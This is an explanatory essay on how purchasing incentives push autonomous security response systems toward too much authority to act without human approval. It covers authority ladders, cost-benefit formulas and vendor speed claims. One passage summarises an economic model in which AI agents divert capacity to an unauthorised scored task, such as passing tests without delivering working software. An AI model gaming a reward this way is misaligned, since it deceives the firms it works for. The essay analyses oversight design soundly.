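# How buyer incentives push autonomous response systems toward unsafe levels of authority

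## What autonomous response systems do and what authority means

An autonomous response system is software that detects an event and can carry out a countermeasure itself. In computer security, countermeasures include cutting a machine off the network, blocking a connection and disabling an account. The software may select them using fixed rules, statistics or a language model. The buyer must decide which countermeasures the system may take on its own and which need a person's approval.

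Suppose at 3 a.m. the software on a company's application server detects a process renaming files in bulk. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key, often renames files this way. The software can isolate the server at once, page an engineer and wait for an answer, or file a report for the morning. If the cause is ransomware, the company loses more files while the software waits. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case in which the renaming comes from a data migration the company approved. The software isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account it runs under, which takes down a service that customers rely on.

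At night, a ransomware attack and a planned migration are both plausible explanations. Sophos (2026), a security firm that sells round-the-clock monitoring, reviewed 661 of its own cases and found that attackers had launched 88% of ransomware payloads outside business hours. Companies also tend to schedule migrations overnight because few customers are online, and few colleagues are around then to explain the activity.

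### From signal to reversal

The process starts with signals, which are log entries from machines, sign-in systems and network equipment. A single signal is seldom conclusive. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) that an anomaly can have a harmless or a malicious cause. The software therefore combines signals into a verdict. Microsoft says its Defender product correlates data from devices, email and accounts into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then acts on them. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes a simpler design, in which fixed rules map each alert to a severity level and a playbook, or prepared list of response steps. Such rules can also forbid any action against approved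 addresses, or delay the response to a medium-risk event until an administrator consents.

The next step is to choose an action, which in an emergency is usually containment. Containment limits the attack without yet removing its cause. NIST advises organisations to consider automating some containment, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to a separate network. It also recommends that staff still be able to choose containment actions manually.

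Execution means sending a command to a firewall, a directory of user accounts or a program on the affected machine, and the command can fail. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* therefore calls for recording the administrator's decision separately from the technical result. Otherwise, if an administrator approved a block but a firewall error stopped it, the record could look as if the administrator had refused it.

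The last step is reversal, when a person or a timer lifts the measure. It should be planned from the start. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a security agent, requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes and attach the script to the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click.

### Authority, capability and autonomy

Authority is the set of actions a system may take without a new human decision. Capability is the set of actions it is technically able to take, permitted or not. In the 3 a.m. case, the software can isolate the server because someone installed it with the necessary credentials. Whether it has the authority to do so depends on a choice the company made, or neglected to make, before that night.

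*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software that keeps online services running, formalizes the distinction. At each step $t$ the system reaches a decision $d_t$, which may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. If the decision is an action $a_t$, it must belong to $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$, the set of actions the system may take without a new human decision. More evidence can make the system more certain of the cause, but it cannot expand its permissions. On this account, a system's autonomy depends on its authority, not on the size of its model or the number of cooperating agents. A simple controller that restarts one crashed program on its own has more authority than a sophisticated investigator that may read every log but change nothing.

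Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classified each by what it had done in evaluation. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and two could change the systems they worked on, within narrow bounds. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in live operation. The audit covers research publications on service operations, so it is a poor guide to which capabilities companies have enabled in the security products they buy. It does show that buyers can infer little about a system's authority from the label "agent".

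A company can also deliberately allow a system to do less than it can. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil grades its AI agents twice, once for what they can do and once for what they may do. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data and could run the whole job from a stated goal, but the company keeps it under supervision because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data downstream. Another, which helps engineers in oil fields, could carry out tasks under supervision but may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well.

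In this scheme, what a system can do sets the upper limit on what it is permitted to do. Reviewers first establish the system's capability, then lower the permitted level until they find the risk acceptable. This limit suits agents that plan their own work but suits fixed rules less well, because antivirus software that cannot plan can still quarantine files without human approval.

"Autonomous" also commonly means able to work for a long time without help. Zheng and colleagues class this as a capability, the highest of their five grades. An agent can have this capability without any authority, for example if it spends a night reading logs but may only write up its findings. A firewall rule that drops a connection in milliseconds exercises authority without having this capability.

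Usage of these terms varies. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security managers, uses "authority" for what an agent may do and "autonomy" for how independently it may do it. The definition of authority above combines the two, because it excludes any action that always waits for consent. Zeltser also notes that a team without a written record of its agents' permissions has to piece them together from tool settings, runbooks and the memory of whoever set up the agents.

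### A ladder of authority

Published scales differ in how many levels they have and how they divide them, but five levels cover the choices a buyer faces. The limits in the table are invented for illustration.

| Rung | What the software does at 3 a.m. | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommend only | Files a report that proposes isolating the server | An engineer reads it and isolates the server by hand, or does not |
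| 2. Act after approval | Prepares the isolation and pages the engineer on call | The engineer consents or refuses, and the server stays online meanwhile |
| 3. Act at once, subject to veto | Isolates the server and alerts the person on duty | The person on duty watches and can cancel the action |
| 4. Act alone within set limits | Isolates the server if it is on the permitted list and fewer than three machines are already offline | Someone set the limits beforehand, and someone reviews the action later |
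| 5. Act alone without set limits | Isolates the server and any other machine or account it links to the attack | People find out afterwards |

A system on either of the two lowest rungs has no authority over the server, however accurate it is. In an article for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser places the biggest jump in authority where the AI can first act without a person approving each action. On this ladder, that is the step from approval to veto.

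*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on generative models in software security, combines the veto and the limits in one level called bounded autonomy. An accountable person decides in advance which class of actions the machine may take at speed. Anything outside that class waits for approval or is unavailable to the machine. There is a practical reason to treat the two safeguards separately, though, because a veto works only if someone is awake, watching and quick enough to use it. In a firm with no night shift, a system that relies on a veto acts alone overnight. If the firm set no limits because the veto seemed sufficient, the system effectively has the highest level of authority during those hours.

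### One product on several rungs

An autonomous response system can have different permissions for different kinds of action, although buyers often ask how autonomous a product is as if it had one setting. In Zeltser's example at SANS, an agent that removes phishing messages may read every mailbox on its own, but a person approves each deletion. Ghanem describes a wider range of permissions for a defensive system. It can rank alerts without supervision and block a source address within limits if the block expires automatically. It can also isolate a production machine, one that serves live users, within limits if the company has tested automatic restoration; otherwise, it needs approval. Retraining the detection model always requires a decision by the accountable owner, because an attacker may have shaped the new data.

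Kang and colleagues add time and data to the definition. They borrow the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself, and write the security version as

$$ODD_{sec} \subseteq A \times T \times D \times P$$

Here $A$ stands for classes of asset, $T$ for periods of time, $D$ for levels of data sensitivity and $P$ for possible responses. The system has authority only over the combinations in the set. In the worked example, it may isolate non-production machines on its own, but actions on customer-facing services need approval from two people. During migrations, or whenever its information about planned changes is missing or out of date, it can only give advice. An exception clause can temporarily allow it to isolate production machines when evidence of ransomware is severe and recent.

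The rule about migrations would have kept the 3 a.m. server online if someone had entered the migration in a calendar the software could read, but in the hypothetical case nobody had. Kang and colleagues have so far applied the framework only to two invented scenarios, not to a working security team. Their work therefore shows how a company could write down a grant of authority, but not whether companies would keep one up to date.

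### Reversibility and breadth

An action's place on the ladder depends heavily on how quickly someone can undo it and how much it disrupts in the meantime. Ghanem ranks reversibility first among five criteria because it limits the damage from an error. The others are how severe the harm would be, how much time is available, whether there is an independent check, and whether an attacker can manipulate the inputs.

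Blocking a single connection is one of the milder responses. It stops traffic between two addresses, a timer can lift it, and a mistake inconveniences whoever was using that connection.

Isolating a laptop affects everything its owner does. According to Microsoft, when Defender isolates a device, it blocks most network traffic but leaves the connection to the security services open, so staff can investigate and release the machine remotely. The isolation also has a time limit. If it was a mistake, one employee loses some working hours. The same command sent to a server can stop work for everyone who uses it, so it is hard to judge an action's breadth from its name without knowing the target.

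One command disables an administrator's account and another restores it, but the lockout can cause widespread damage in the meantime. If a company links its internal directory to Microsoft's cloud directory, Microsoft disables the account in both. Automated jobs that run under the account may fail, and the person locked out may be the one who knows how to repair them. In the other scenario from Kang and colleagues, clocks drift apart during maintenance, so time-based login codes stop matching. The software wrongly classifies the burst of failed logins as an attack and revokes credentials across the whole organisation.

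*SENTINEL-RL* lets its agent act alone only when an action is reversible, such as cutting a live session, and requires a person's authorisation for wiping data or destroying a credential. This rule doesn't account for how widely an action disrupts the network. Quarantining a company's only DNS server, which translates names into network addresses, is easy to reverse but would disrupt nearly everything until someone reversed it. The design therefore also tests each containment action on a simulated copy of the network first, to catch such mistakes.

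A buyer can often replace a broad action with a narrower one and then safely grant more authority. Microsoft offers a measure that stops a suspect identity from being used against protected devices but leaves the account enabled. The SANS article argues that Zeltser's phishing agent can handle routine removals by itself if it moves messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them.

### Who takes part in the decision

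The people who use these systems day to day usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. In the typical SOC described by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a central tool collects logs, checks them against rules and produces alerts, which analysts sort by urgency. The team is separate from the staff who run the digital services. This separation guards against conflicts of interest, but it also means that an analyst who sees a burst of file renaming may not know about a migration that would explain it.

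An organisation that cannot staff a security operations centre overnight can buy managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which an outside firm watches its systems and may act on them. According to TechTarget's *managed detection and response (MDR)*, providers differ most in how far they respond, and each decides which work it leaves to the customer. NIST suggests that organisations consider giving internet and cloud providers the authority to contain certain attacks automatically on their behalf, such as large floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline.

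The purchase itself brings in people with different stakes:

- The vendor designs the system, chooses its initial settings and earns money when customers adopt it.
- The purchasing executive answers for the budget and for breaches, and may never handle an alert.
- The analyst gets the page at 3 a.m. and has to clean up after a mistaken action, meaning a countermeasure against something harmless or one broader than the threat required.
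- The insurer may pay for part of a loss and can set conditions on cover.
- Outsiders, such as a hospital's patients or an online shop's customers, depend on the buyer's systems and normally have no say in the contract.

Ghanem proposes that a named owner set the limits and answer for the results, independently of the team that builds or operates the models. An executive who signs the contract and accepts the vendor's initial settings has taken on that role, perhaps without realizing it.

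Trading algorithms are also autonomous response systems. They respond to price movements by placing or cancelling orders before anyone could approve the action. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *algorithmic trading* entry covers software that sets such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order with limited or no human intervention, but excludes software that only routes orders. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) reports that, under the EU markets regulator's reading of its own rule, trading can qualify if an algorithm determines any aspect of it beyond routing and post-trade processing. A trader who picks the share and the amount but leaves the timing to software may therefore have delegated enough to qualify. Trades are harder to reverse than actions in network defence. A firm can cancel an order that is still waiting, but once another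 party has filled it, the firm usually has to make an offsetting trade at whatever price is available.

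## When a grant of authority is unsafe

In the 3 a.m. case, waiting risks losing more files, and acting at once risks taking down a healthy service. A safe grant of authority balances these risks. Over-delegation means granting more authority than the level that minimises total expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. This total includes losses to people other than the buyer. Under-delegation means requiring approval where the delay does more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

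### Weighing delay against mistakes

Take one kind of action, such as isolating a server, and describe it with five quantities:

- $p$ is precision, the share of the system's actions that hit real threats.
- $D$ is the extra loss from waiting for approval if the attack is real.
- $w$ is the labour cost of one approval.
- $h$ is the share of mistaken actions that a reviewer would stop.
- $C$ is the cost of one mistaken action.

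If the system acts alone, the company's expected loss is $(1-p)C$, on top of whatever the attack does before any response could reach it. If the system asks first, the company pays for the approval, suffers the delay whenever the attack is real, and still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer lets through:

$$w + pD + (1-p)(1-h)C$$

Acting alone is therefore better when

$$pD + w > (1-p)hC$$

The left side is what approval costs and the right side is what it saves.

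As an invented example, suppose the system's precision is 0.99, the figure Microsoft claims for its automatic containment. Suppose also that waiting for approval costs \$20,000 if the attack is real, each approval costs \$50 in labour, and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes. Requiring approval then costs an average of \$19,850 per alert and prevents one mistake in every 200 alerts, so the company should let the system act alone if a mistaken isolation costs less than \$3.97 million. At a precision of 0.80, approval prevents one mistake in every ten alerts, and the limit drops to \$160,500.

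Nearly all of the \$3.97 million comes from the delay. If waiting cost nothing, the \$50 of labour would justify acting alone only up to \$10,000. Rules for less urgent work leave out the cost of delay. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies language-model agents that can hand a task back to a person. It concludes that an agent should act if its chance of being right is above $1 - c_\ell/c_w$, where $c_\ell$ is the cost of the person's labour and $c_w$ is the cost of an error. This is the test above with $D = 0$ and a perfect reviewer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that survive review, but its rule also has no term for delay, because a scanned invoice can usually wait until morning.

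*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed an earlier version of the comparison. Its method requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both the person and the machine, the harm or benefit of each outcome, and the prior probability of a failure. Buyers easily overlook the prior. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. Its precision is about 99% if one event in ten is an attack, but only about 50% if one event in a thousand is. A precision figure from one company's network may therefore be badly wrong for another's.

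A buyer also needs to know the accuracy of the system it is buying, which may be well below that of the best available. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot that can either act on its own diagnosis of a failure or ask a person. At 40% accuracy, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so the robot should ask. At 80%, acting has an expected cost of 3.0 and asking 4.8, so it should act. If the cost of asking is high enough, the robot should never ask, however poor its diagnosis.

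### Losses that fall on other people

When a shop's server goes down by mistake, the shop loses sales and its customers lose time, and perhaps money. Suppose the buyer bears only a share $s$ of the cost $C$. A buyer who considers only its own losses will let the system act alone when

$$pD + w > (1-p)hsC$$

| Precision | Acting alone is safe up to | A buyer bearing a quarter of the cost goes up to |
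|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | \$3.97 million | \$15.88 million |
| 0.80 | \$160,500 | \$642,000 |

With the same invented figures, a buyer with $s = 0.25$ and a precision of 0.99 over-delegates whenever a mistaken action costs between \$3.97 million and \$15.88 million, even if it has estimated every quantity correctly.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, reaches a similar result with a model in which a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defence. A breach costs the firm $L$ and society as a whole $(1+e)L$, so the firm bears $1/(1+e)$ of the damage. Choi proves that the firm never deploys less AI than would be best for society. In a numerical example, a financial firm that bears half the damage chooses a deployment level of 1.84 on the model's index, while a regulator who can limit deployment but not set the firm's defence spending would choose 0.26. Choi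 assumed the size of the outside losses, so these figures are not estimates for real banks. The model is also about breaches that reach further because the AI has broad access, not about mistaken containment.

Delay can hurt outsiders too. Ransomware in a hospital harms patients, and stolen records harm the people they describe. If the buyer also bears only a quarter of the delay cost $D$, its limit at a precision of 0.99 is \$4.00 million, almost exactly the safe limit. If it bears a tenth of the delay cost and a quarter of the mistake cost, its limit falls to about \$1.62 million and it grants too little authority. Outside losses push a buyer towards granting too much authority only when it avoids a larger share of the cost of mistakes than of the cost of delay.

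### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each action separately, but software repeats its errors. A detection rule that mistakes a nightly migration for ransomware may isolate every server running that job, including the backups that would have kept the service online. The combined harm is then far greater than the harm from one isolation multiplied by the number of servers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related problem, in which an unreviewed error feeds into later actions that nobody reviews either. If the expected harm from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, review would not be worthwhile for any action considered alone. When errors spread, however, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78%, and it falls to 8% if the expected harm is four fifths of the review cost. The exact shares depend on how fast errors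 are assumed to spread.

The reviewer's errors can also coincide with the system's. Ghanem writes the chance that a flaw escapes both a maker and a checker as the product of their average error rates plus a covariance, which is positive when both struggle with the same cases. For example, an engineer woken at 3 a.m. sees the same burst of renaming that misled the software, and may be misled too. A company that measures $h$ on easy practice cases will therefore overestimate it.

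Attackers adapt, so $p$ can fall after the purchase. An attacker who works out what triggers an isolation can imitate the trigger and make the defender shut down its own servers. Precision measured against last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence of precision against an opponent who is trying to cause mistaken actions.

Reviewers sometimes reject real alarms, but the formula assumes they never do. Suppose the reviewer wrongly dismisses 2% of real attacks and each dismissal costs \$500,000 instead of the \$20,000 for a delay. At a precision of 0.99, the limit rises from \$3.97 million to about \$5.87 million, so the correction favours more authority in this example.

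Two further gaps make a grant of authority look safer than it is. Averages treat a 1% chance of losing \$50 million the same as a certain loss of \$500,000, although the larger loss might close the company. Precision counts any action against a real threat as correct, even one much broader than necessary, so shutting down a whole site to stop one infected laptop would not lower $p$.

### Three hard cases

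Suppose software detects a hospital's infusion pump contacting an unknown address and cuts it off the network, and the hospital values a death at \$10 million for planning purposes. If a mistaken disconnection has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, that adds \$10,000 to $C$, and under the earlier figures the software should act alone. If the patient depends on dose changes sent over the network and the chance is one in two, $C$ exceeds \$5 million and a person should decide. An infected pump can also injure a patient, so $D$ is uncertain as well. The answer depends on whether the pump is in a storeroom or attached to someone, and the security software may lack that information. A single permission for "medical devices" would therefore give the software too much authority on some wards and too little on others. Ghanem leaves physical systems out of his framework because their effects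 often cannot be undone.

A domain administrator's account, which controls the other accounts and machines on a company's network, is a difficult case because waiting and mistakenly locking the account are both very costly. If waiting costs \$2 million, acting alone passes the test even at a precision of 0.80, as long as a mistaken lockout costs no more than about \$16 million. But the cost of a lockout depends on whether someone else holds an emergency account, and an attacker may trigger the lockout deliberately to keep the defenders out. If a narrower action, such as ending the suspicious session, would stop the attack just as well, the company does not need to give the system authority to disable the account, even though disabling it at once is better than waiting.

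A reviewer who approves everything exposes a weakness in the test. With $h = 0$, approval prevents no mistakes, so acting alone always comes out ahead, however expensive the mistakes are. Even at $h = 0.1$ the limit is \$19.85 million, compared with about \$2.2 million at $h = 0.9$. A company could therefore make almost any grant of authority look safe by neglecting its reviewers. A useless approval step does only add delay, but to judge whether the grant is safe, the company has to compare acting alone with the best review it could reasonably organise.

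*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a cost-benefit decision, and shallow review as the rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Ghanem suggests planting known faults to measure how many a reviewer catches, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In his view, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing at all. He also expects that, when there are many alerts, auditing a sample of tightly limited automatic actions will catch more errors than asking people to approve each one, a hypothesis he proposes to test.

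### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, long before these products existed, the human factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley described three related problems with the use of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when an operator stops checking an autopilot. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, often after false alarms. They attribute many of those alarms to designers who balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the real event is. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks have not been automated.

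Over-delegation is closest to abuse, because both usually begin with a manager's decision rather than an operator's, but either can occur without the other. A company that sends one analyst 500 approval requests a night commits abuse by creating a miserable and probably useless job, but it has not over-delegated, because its software has no authority to act. Another company might study its analysts carefully and still over-delegate because it ignored its customers' losses. Under-delegation is similarly distinct from disuse, since an executive can require approval for everything before any operator has used the product.

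Parasuraman and Riley also note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. For example, if an executive grants too much authority, a run of mistaken isolations may lead the engineers to switch the feature off. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, likewise report that operators often rely too much on automated aids and often underuse them. One explanation in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) is that people misjudge how useful the automated or the manual option would be. In the terms used here, they have the wrong values for $p$, $h$, $C$ or $D$, which can lead them to rely on automation too much or too little.

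### The argument that buyers over-delegate

The case that purchasing pushes authority too high has five premises:

1. Buyers value immediate action.
2. They cannot check how often the system errs.
3. Sellers reward wide authority and make it the default.
4. Approval costs money, and staff who have been cut are hard to restore.
5. Part of the harm from mistakes falls on others.

Therefore buyers set authority too high.

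Buyers can reasonably value speed, since delay is the largest factor in the worked example. Buyers who don't know the error rate delegate too much if they assume an optimistic figure, which the seller can influence. A cautious buyer might assume the worst instead. A buyer who believes the precision is 0.99 when it is actually 0.80 will accept mistakes about 25 times as costly as it should. In the worked example, this does far more damage than bearing only a quarter of the loss, which multiplies the limit on acceptable mistakes by four.

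*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) partly supports the premises about checking and defaults. Park argues that companies that use commercial language models for advice inherit the vendor's value judgements, which they can neither see nor renegotiate. Prompts and workflows can change a model's recommendations only within limits set by the vendor's training. The support is partial because Park tested advice on business decisions, whereas the buyer of a containment product can usually at least change its permissions.

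Labour savings matter most for routine alerts. If delay costs only \$100, a \$50 approval is about a third of the total cost of asking a person. These savings are real, so taking them doesn't by itself mean a company has delegated too much. The danger is that the company lays off its night shift because of a precision figure that later proves wrong, and then has nobody to approve the system's actions overnight.

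The premise about harm to others has the most support from formal theory. Besides Choi's model, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models competing firms that choose how many AI agents to deploy and how much to spend on checking them. As a firm's liability for unchecked failures approaches zero, its spending on checks falls towards the minimum feasible level. As explained above, this supports the conclusion only if firms escape less of the cost of delay than of the cost of failures.

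### A model of market discipline

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines whether markets deter careless delegation, given that a firm whose software misbehaves loses money. It uses a model published in November by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements. Each firm in the model delegates computing capacity to an AI agent that values the firm's profit but also values a score it can earn from an unauthorised task, such as passing a software test without delivering working software. The owner knows this but cannot enforce limits on how the agent uses the capacity. The more capacity all the agents divert, the more likely a shared loss that destroys part of the economy's output.

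An agent that diverts some of its capacity does so up to the point where

$$m(X)\,\Pi_a = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b}$$

On the left, $\Pi_a$ is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and $m(X)$ is the share of profit that people expect to keep, given total diversion $X$. The right side is the extra score from diverting one more unit. It rises with $\psi$, the agent's weight on the score, and falls as the diverted amount $b$ grows; $b_0$ is a constant.

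Price changes discourage diversion. If all the agents divert more, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable, which raises $\Pi_a$. The common loss weakens this effect because it reduces profits but doesn't affect the agents' scores. As diversion rises, $m(X)$ falls and useful work becomes somewhat less attractive. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy can settle at about 3%, 35% or 87% diversion, depending on what the agents expect each other to do.

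Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. Each owner takes wages and the common risk as given, although their combined choices affect both. In a one-sector economy, under conditions that keep the risk feedback moderate, owners install too much. In Pinter's illustration, they choose 1.00 unit when 0.86 would be best. With two sectors, the result can reverse because expanding one sector can raise the price of the other sector's product and draw that sector's agents back to useful work. In the main two-sector example, owners invest too much in one sector and too little in the other.

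The one-sector result supports the premise about harm to others, since owners neglect a risk that they impose on everyone. Support for the rest of the argument is much weaker. The model has no vendors or default settings, and it assumes that owners know what their agents want, so it cannot show that buyers are unable to check error rates. It also provides some evidence against the idea that firms spend too little on oversight. When Pinter lets owners pay for verification, they do not necessarily buy too little of it, though moving a little spending from capacity to verification would raise welfare. The model also deals with a different kind of failure and a different decision. Software that isolates a healthy server usually does so by mistake, and its buyer is deciding what needs approval, not how much computing power to install.

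### The opposite prediction

Many people who work in security would expect the opposite error, delegating too little. If the company's own software takes down its website, the cause is obvious and the executive who deployed it has to explain it to the board, whereas much of the blame goes to the attacker if an attacker does the same damage while an approval request sits unanswered. The executive may therefore weigh each dollar of outage caused by the software more heavily than the company does. If the executive weighs it four times as heavily, the limit in the worked example falls from \$3.97 million to \$992,500, and the executive under-delegates wherever a mistake would cost an amount in between.

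SecurityWeek's opinion piece *Security Automation is About Trust, Not Technology* describes this reluctance from a practitioner's side. It argues that security teams want automation but doubt the accuracy of detection and fear the damage from a wrong containment. That fear may be sound where precision is low. A survey covered in Bloomberg Government's *Security Execs Say Internal Mayhem Makes Cyber Attacks Worse* (2025) found that many companies lack clear lines of authority in an attack, which delays their emergency response. The survey came from a company that sells incident-management software. Still, unclear authority would make $D$ larger, because a request for approval may pass between several people before anyone answers it.

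In Choi's model, firms can also be cautious without fearing blame. When breaches cause very large losses and a firm can't limit what a capable system can access, better AI can lead the firm to deploy less of it. In the healthcare illustration, deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as the AI's capability rises from 0.5 to 2. The final level is far below the 4.00 that a firm ignoring security risk would choose at the higher capability, but it is still above the regulator's best level, which is zero once Choi adds an assumed level of harm to outsiders. A buyer such as a hospital can therefore hold back a great deal, for reasons that make sense to it, and still grant more authority than is safe for its patients.

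## What vendors claim about speed and accuracy

Vendors make two main claims for letting software act without approval: attackers move too fast for people to respond, and the software is seldom wrong.

### How fast attackers move

An attacker who breaks into one employee's laptop usually wants something stored elsewhere, so they then try to reach other machines. Security firms call the time between the break-in and the first move to another machine "breakout time". CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, published by one of the largest security vendors, puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024 and 98 in 2021. The fastest group needed 27 seconds.

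Some attackers can steal data without moving to a second machine. In one case CrowdStrike describes, an intruder persuaded an employee of a US law firm to grant remote access to a workstation. Less than three minutes later, the intruder tried to send files out with a transfer program, but the firewall blocked it. Ten seconds after that, the intruder opened Google Drive, and began copying files to it just over four minutes after gaining access.

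People respond much more slowly. Kohgadai (2026) reports in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* that analysts take an average of 55 minutes to open an alert and then about 75 minutes to investigate it. The medians are 23 and about 45 minutes. Even if an alert fires at the moment of the break-in, the average intruder reaches a second machine 26 minutes before the average analyst opens the alert. Teams presumably open urgent alerts sooner, but CrowdStrike's own long-standing advice, the 1-10-60 rule, allowed an hour for the response, which is now twice the average breakout time.

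A late response can also be much more expensive than an early one. *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident response business Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), describes ransomware groups that attack backups, sign-in systems and the software that manages virtual machines, so that the victim has nothing to restore from. A company that isolates one laptop in time loses only the work on that laptop, but if it waits until the attacker controls those systems, it may have to rebuild its network or pay the ransom.

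### What breakout times measure

CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) based its 2018 breakout times only on intrusions in which the firm detected movement to another machine and could tell who was responsible. For 2020, CrowdStrike averaged breakout times across the hands-on intrusions for which it could work one out. If it still uses this approach, the 29-minute figure leaves out every intruder who gave up, or whom defenders stopped, before reaching a second machine. Slow intruders are easier to stop, so the sample probably contains too many fast ones. CrowdStrike also acknowledged that breakout times depend on the victim, because attackers move faster through badly defended networks.

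An average can also understate the danger. The criminal groups' breakout time averaged more than an hour in 2020, but 44% of their breakouts took less than 30 minutes.

The bigger problem for the speed argument is that breakout time is measured from the break-in, while the approval delay starts only when the software raises an alert. Kutscher reports that attackers in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. A company that takes two weeks to notice an attacker gains little by skipping a 20-minute approval.

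Mandiant also reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This happened because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, so the figure doesn't measure how fast attackers move through a network. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, hand-offs of this kind appeared in 9% of the investigations.

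Faster response is also only one remedy for a fast attack. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), the incident responder Matt Bromiley recalls an intrusion in which the attacker went from exploring the network to spreading across it within minutes. Afterwards the victim's team wished it had kept an accurate inventory of its software suppliers, logged outgoing traffic and given its service accounts narrower access. Narrower access would have limited the damage from a slow response without giving any software more authority.

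### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft illustrates the case for autonomous response with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. Microsoft Defender isolated an infected workstation without help from staff.

| Time | Event | Seconds since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | A user opens a malicious file. It starts a legitimate Windows program, which fetches more code from the attacker | |
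| 09:23:20 | The new code runs, and two detection engines raise alerts within the same second | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender links the alerts, finds no sign of spread and chooses to isolate the device | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | Defender starts the isolation procedure | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The workstation loses all connections except Defender's own | 128 |

Microsoft saw no further malicious activity, and the analyst who took over found a contained machine and a full record of what had happened. QNET's analysts could not realistically have been relied on to read and understand two alerts and isolate the machine in that time.

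Defender took 102 of the 128 seconds to reach a decision. An approval step would have come after that, so waiting even a minute for an engineer to respond would have increased the total by nearly half. But the user may have opened the file almost an hour before the first alert. Even without an approval step, 128 seconds would have been too slow against the 27-second attacker in CrowdStrike's report.

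Microsoft writes that waiting for a person "could have been the difference" between a contained infection and stolen credentials. That is plausible, but the attacker had not yet tried to reach another machine, and nobody knows what they would have done with more time. Microsoft also chose which customer to write about. The example shows that the feature can work, but readers can't tell from one success how often it isolates the wrong machine.

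### Which actions speed justifies

The response system at QNET had narrow authority. Microsoft currently supports automatic isolation only on workstations, and each isolation is temporary and reversible. The speed argument is convincing for an action like this, and buyers have good reason to want it taken immediately.

Once the workstation is offline, though, most of the urgency is gone. Staff can take an hour to decide whether to wipe it or reset its owner's passwords, because the attacker can do little in the meantime. Fast containment therefore weakens the case for letting software carry out the later steps alone. The exception is an attacker who already has stolen passwords and can still sign in elsewhere after the workstation is isolated.

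Attack speed also has no effect on how much harm a mistake does. A ransomware group can do the most damage by attacking backup servers and sign-in systems, but isolating those systems by mistake would also disrupt the most people. A buyer who considers only breakout times would give the software authority over these systems first.

In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* (2026), Dov Yoran, who runs a startup selling AI for investigations, says there is "no way" a human-powered response can keep up with machine-powered attacks. In the same article, Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks makes the narrower claim that companies could fully automate the response to known threats and leave people to examine new ones. Paul Nguyen of Permiso, an identity security startup, says customers hesitate because they worry about being fired if they take down the chief executive's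 email.

### What 99% precision means

Microsoft says Defender isolates a device only when it reaches a verdict at a threshold maintained at 99% precision. At exactly 99%, about 100 of every 10,000 isolations would be mistaken. That error rate is a share of the isolations Defender carries out, not of all the machines it monitors, and it doesn't include attacks Defender misses.

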